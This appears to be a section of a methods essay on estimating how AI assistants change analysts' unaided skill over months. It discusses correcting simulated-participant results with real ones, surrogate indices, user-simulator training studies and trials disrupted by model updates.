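In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of using simulated participants as evidence about people. In the first, researchers show that simulated and real people gave similar results in earlier studies, then treat them as interchangeable in a new one. In the second, they run the new study on both simulated people and some real ones, then use the real results to correct the simulated ones statistically.

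Treating simulated and real people as interchangeable is risky even when their results have matched well. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison covering 156 experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A positive result from simulated participants may therefore be very weak evidence that people would respond the same way.

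Small errors can also substantially bias a comparison if they differ between the groups. Suppose simulated analysts lose 3 points too few with an assistant that writes whole forecasts, and 3 too many with one that asks them to try first. The errors cancel in the overall average but change the estimated difference between the assistants by 6 points. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. Using them in place of human labels still biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

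Hullman and colleagues accept uncorrected simulations for exploring ideas and choosing which studies to run. For confirming an effect, they recommend the correction.

### The correction

Each of the 100 real analysts needs a simulated counterpart that starts with her test scores, experience and habits, and then works with the same assistant for the same eight weeks. The firm also runs 2,000 other simulated analysts, whose starting points follow the same distribution. For everyone, it records the change in unaided score from week one to week eight. Then

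corrected average = average change of the 2,000 simulated analysts + average of (real change − counterpart's change) over the 100 real analysts

Suppose the 2,000 simulated analysts gain 2 points on average, the 100 counterparts gain 1, and the 100 real analysts lose 5. The average gap between the real analysts and their counterparts is −6, so the corrected average is 2 − 6 = −4. This differs from the real analysts' −5 because their counterparts gained one point less than the full simulated group. That suggests the firm happened to recruit people slightly more likely to lose skill.

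The corrected average can be unbiased even if the simulator is badly biased, as it is here. But the real analysts must represent the users the firm cares about, and the developer must not have trained the simulator on those analysts' results. If a fifth of the analysts drop out, the correction applies only to people like those who stayed.

Whether the simulation saves money depends on the standard error, which measures how far an average from a sample of this size typically falls from the true one. Suppose both real and simulated changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With the real analysts alone, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2.0. With the correction, it is

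√(variance of the gap / 100 + 400 / 2,000)

If ρ is the correlation between real people's changes and those of their simulated counterparts, the variance of the gap is 800(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 160 and the standard error is √(1.6 + 0.2), or about 1.3. At a correlation of zero, the variance is 800 and the standard error rises to about 2.9. The simulation then makes the estimate worse, because subtracting an unrelated number from each real result only adds noise.

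The remedy is to give the simulation less weight:

corrected average = real average − λ × (counterparts' average − average of the 2,000)

A λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the simulation. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and they choose the λ that minimizes the standard error.

| Correlation between real and simulated change | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Real people needed for the same precision without simulation |
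|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.75 | 131 |
| 0.2 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 104 |
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.00 | 100 |

To compare two assistants, the firm would need 100 real analysts using each. The 95% interval for the difference would be about ±5.5 points with data from real analysts alone and ±3.7 with the full correction at a correlation of 0.8. A true difference of 5 points would usually be detected with the correction but could easily be missed without it.

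### Predicting who will change

The simulator improves precision only if it can predict which analysts will change more than others. Giving everyone the same forecast would add no precision, even if that forecast equaled the true average, because it would cancel out of the formula and leave only the real analysts' average.

Predicting someone's score is also easier than predicting how it will change. A simulator that repeated each analyst's first score might predict her last one quite well, but it would not show who had gained or lost skill. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations built from interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, but most of that accuracy could come from reproducing opinions that stayed the same.

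So far, the gains from the correction have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another project applied the method to two social surveys and gained up to 14%. In the formula above, a 13% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Predicting eight weeks of change in skill is probably harder than predicting one answer, especially since personas have only weakly reproduced day-to-day changes within a person.

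If each simulated analyst costs 3% as much as a real participant, 2,000 of them would cost as much as 60 more real ones. With 160 real analysts and no simulation, the standard error would be 1.6. The simulation would be the better purchase only if the correlation were at least a little above 0.6. The firm could run fewer simulated analysts, but it would still need enough real ones to estimate the gap. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected that many human results would be just as happy using those alone.

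### Forecasting month six from week two

The correction saves participants but no time, because the real analysts still have to use the assistant for the full period. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate long-term effects sooner. Their method combines a short experiment with past records of other people that include both short-term and long-term outcomes:

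1. In the past records, estimate the average long-term outcome for people with each combination of short-term results. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the short experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

They tested it on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the employment effect measured over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

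The method requires a sound experiment and two strong assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that once we know someone's short-term results, knowing their treatment would not improve our prediction of their long-term outcome. *Comparability* means that short-term results predict the long-term outcome equally well in the experiment and in the past records. We can't test either assumption with these two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

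Assisted scores can violate surrogacy badly. Suppose past records show that analysts who scored 10 points higher with the assistant in week two scored 5 points higher without it in month six, because able analysts do well at both. A new version that writes the whole forecast then raises assisted scores by 20 points. The index would predict a 10-point gain in unaided skill, even if analysts lost skill because they had stopped practising. This is the surrogate paradox, in which the short-term measure gives the wrong sign for the long-term effect.

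Bastani and colleagues found this reversal when GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores but lowered their exam scores. Trattner also cites a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that used 30 months of records from 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students adopted AI, their estimated homework scores rose while their closed-book exam scores fell. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimates depend on assumptions about who adopted it and when. Still, a surrogate index based on homework would probably have forecast an improvement.

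An unaided test in week two would be a much better short-term measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts agreed that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-term outcome than the short-term version of the same outcome, and that effects seldom change sign over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that an index using 14 days of Netflix data led to the same statistical conclusion as the measured 63-day effect about 95% of the time. The index did less well at finding successes, identifying 79% and 65% of them in two analyses.

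Platforms mostly want to forecast whether people will keep using a service, not what people can do without it. Sigerson and colleagues also list exceptions that are closer to the analyst's situation. In one, Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Huang and Vishnoi's delegation equations show how even a test taken without AI could mislead. The modeled user who delegates less is equally skilled in session two with a weaker or a stronger AI, but by session eight she is highly skilled only with the weaker one. Adding the share of work she delegates to the surrogate index would help a little, since by session two it is already 13% with the weaker AI and 19% with the stronger one. But if the past records came from users of the weaker AI, the index would still forecast high skill with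 either AI. Surrogacy fails here because the assistant keeps affecting her after session two. Sigerson and colleagues call this an open problem for any permanent change to a product, and conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

### Testing the assistant that a simulator helped to train

Developers can also judge a simulator by its effect on an assistant trained with it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, researchers trained copies of a small language model on conversations with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

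They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 51% | 47% to 55% |
| Trained with user based on real messages, against untrained | 58% | 54% to 62% |
| Trained with user based on real messages, against trained with role-playing user | 57% | 53% to 61% |

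In simulation, training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained version. With the simulator based on real messages, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. Testing an assistant on a simulator it wasn't trained with can therefore reveal some of these failures before researchers recruit participants.

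Using a larger model helped significantly when the simulator was trained on real messages, but not when a model was role-playing the user. This supports collecting better human data before moving to a larger simulator.

But people chose the reply they preferred during a single sitting. They could prefer an assistant that did all the work for them, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone wrote better afterwards. To judge simulators of long-term use in the same way, developers would have to train one assistant with simulated users who can lose skill and another with simulated users who can't, then compare real people's unaided scores after several weeks with each assistant.

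### Choosing what to test on people

Nobody can run such a study for every change to an assistant. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. Benchmarks without a user, to screen for basic ability.
2. Simulated users, to compare designs for working with people.
3. Real participants, for systems close to release or to establish how well teams perform in a new field.

If the second tier's simulated analysts can't lose skill, it may reject an assistant that makes analysts try the work themselves first. Nobody would discover the mistake, because that assistant would never reach the third tier. The firm could guard against this by occasionally testing a rejected design with the real analysts. It should also treat close rankings as ties, because simulated results are least reliable for small effects. In four experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations predicted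 the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both misses were among the smaller effects.

For the third tier, Trattner's protocol separates immediate correction, transfer to new items and change over time, which a single score would combine. Trattner designed it for fact-checking, but the firm could adapt it to forecasts.

Immediate correction is how much better people judge an item after the AI has helped with it. To measure transfer, researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of practice, wait perhaps 7 to 14 days, and then test everyone on new items without AI:

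transfer effect = average delayed score after AI practice − average delayed score after the comparison activity

In Trattner's invented example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after doing something unrelated. The transfer effect is zero compared with practising alone and 10 points compared with the unrelated activity. A developer could truthfully report either result, so they have to state which comparison they used.

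Neither number measures change over time, which requires repeated tests. Trattner recommends longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work.

Trattner also describes a study that shows how easily these comparisons can go wrong. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to see the AI's answer first, see the evidence first, or practise with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 returned to judge new health claims. Researchers couldn't tell whether the two AI versions differed in transfer. On a test just after practice, the two AI groups scored 19 and 28 points higher with AI than without it. But they answered all the questions with AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected these differences. Randomising which questions came with AI would have avoided this problem.

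### When the model has already been replaced

Six months is a long time for an AI product. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. It also describes a biology trial during which four new frontier models launched.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version during a trial and treating the result as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it may describe a model that nobody uses any more. If the firm updates the assistant during the trial, the result combines the effects of several versions, and researchers can't tell which version caused what. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials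 for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. The remedies they found include standard sets of tasks and records of each version of the test. These would make it easier to repeat a study with a new model, but wouldn't reduce the time needed to observe six months of use.

Some findings will probably still apply after the AI model is replaced. In the transition rule sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, xₜ, dₜ), a new model immediately changes xₜ, which includes how much work analysts hand over and how many errors they see. The rule g describes people, including how fast an unpractised skill fades and how much they learn from doing a forecast alone. The firm could estimate g in a six-month study, measure xₜ for the new model in two weeks, and use both to calculate the likely path of skill. The old study's figures for uplift, trust and delegation would be much less useful for the new model.

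There is a little evidence that the direction of an effect can stay the same when the model changes. Pupils did worse in unaided maths after practising with GPT-4 in 2023, and so did adults in a study by Liu and colleagues after practising with GPT-5. But the people, tasks and tests all differed, so we can't tell whether the size of the effect changed.

The rule g could also change with the model. A better assistant might explain its forecasts so well that analysts learn from work they hand over. If it makes very few errors, analysts may stop looking for them. If they hand over 95% of their work, they will be handing over more than anyone in the original study did. The analysts may change too, since people who trained with AI from the start may never have had the skill that earlier analysts were losing. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices work well only for experiments of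 the same kind, and can become outdated even then.

The firm could check the old rule by recording its prediction for each new version, then following a small group of analysts who use that version and take regular unaided tests. With 30 analysts and the same 20-point spread, the 95% interval would be about ±7 points, so the firm would detect only a large error in the rule.
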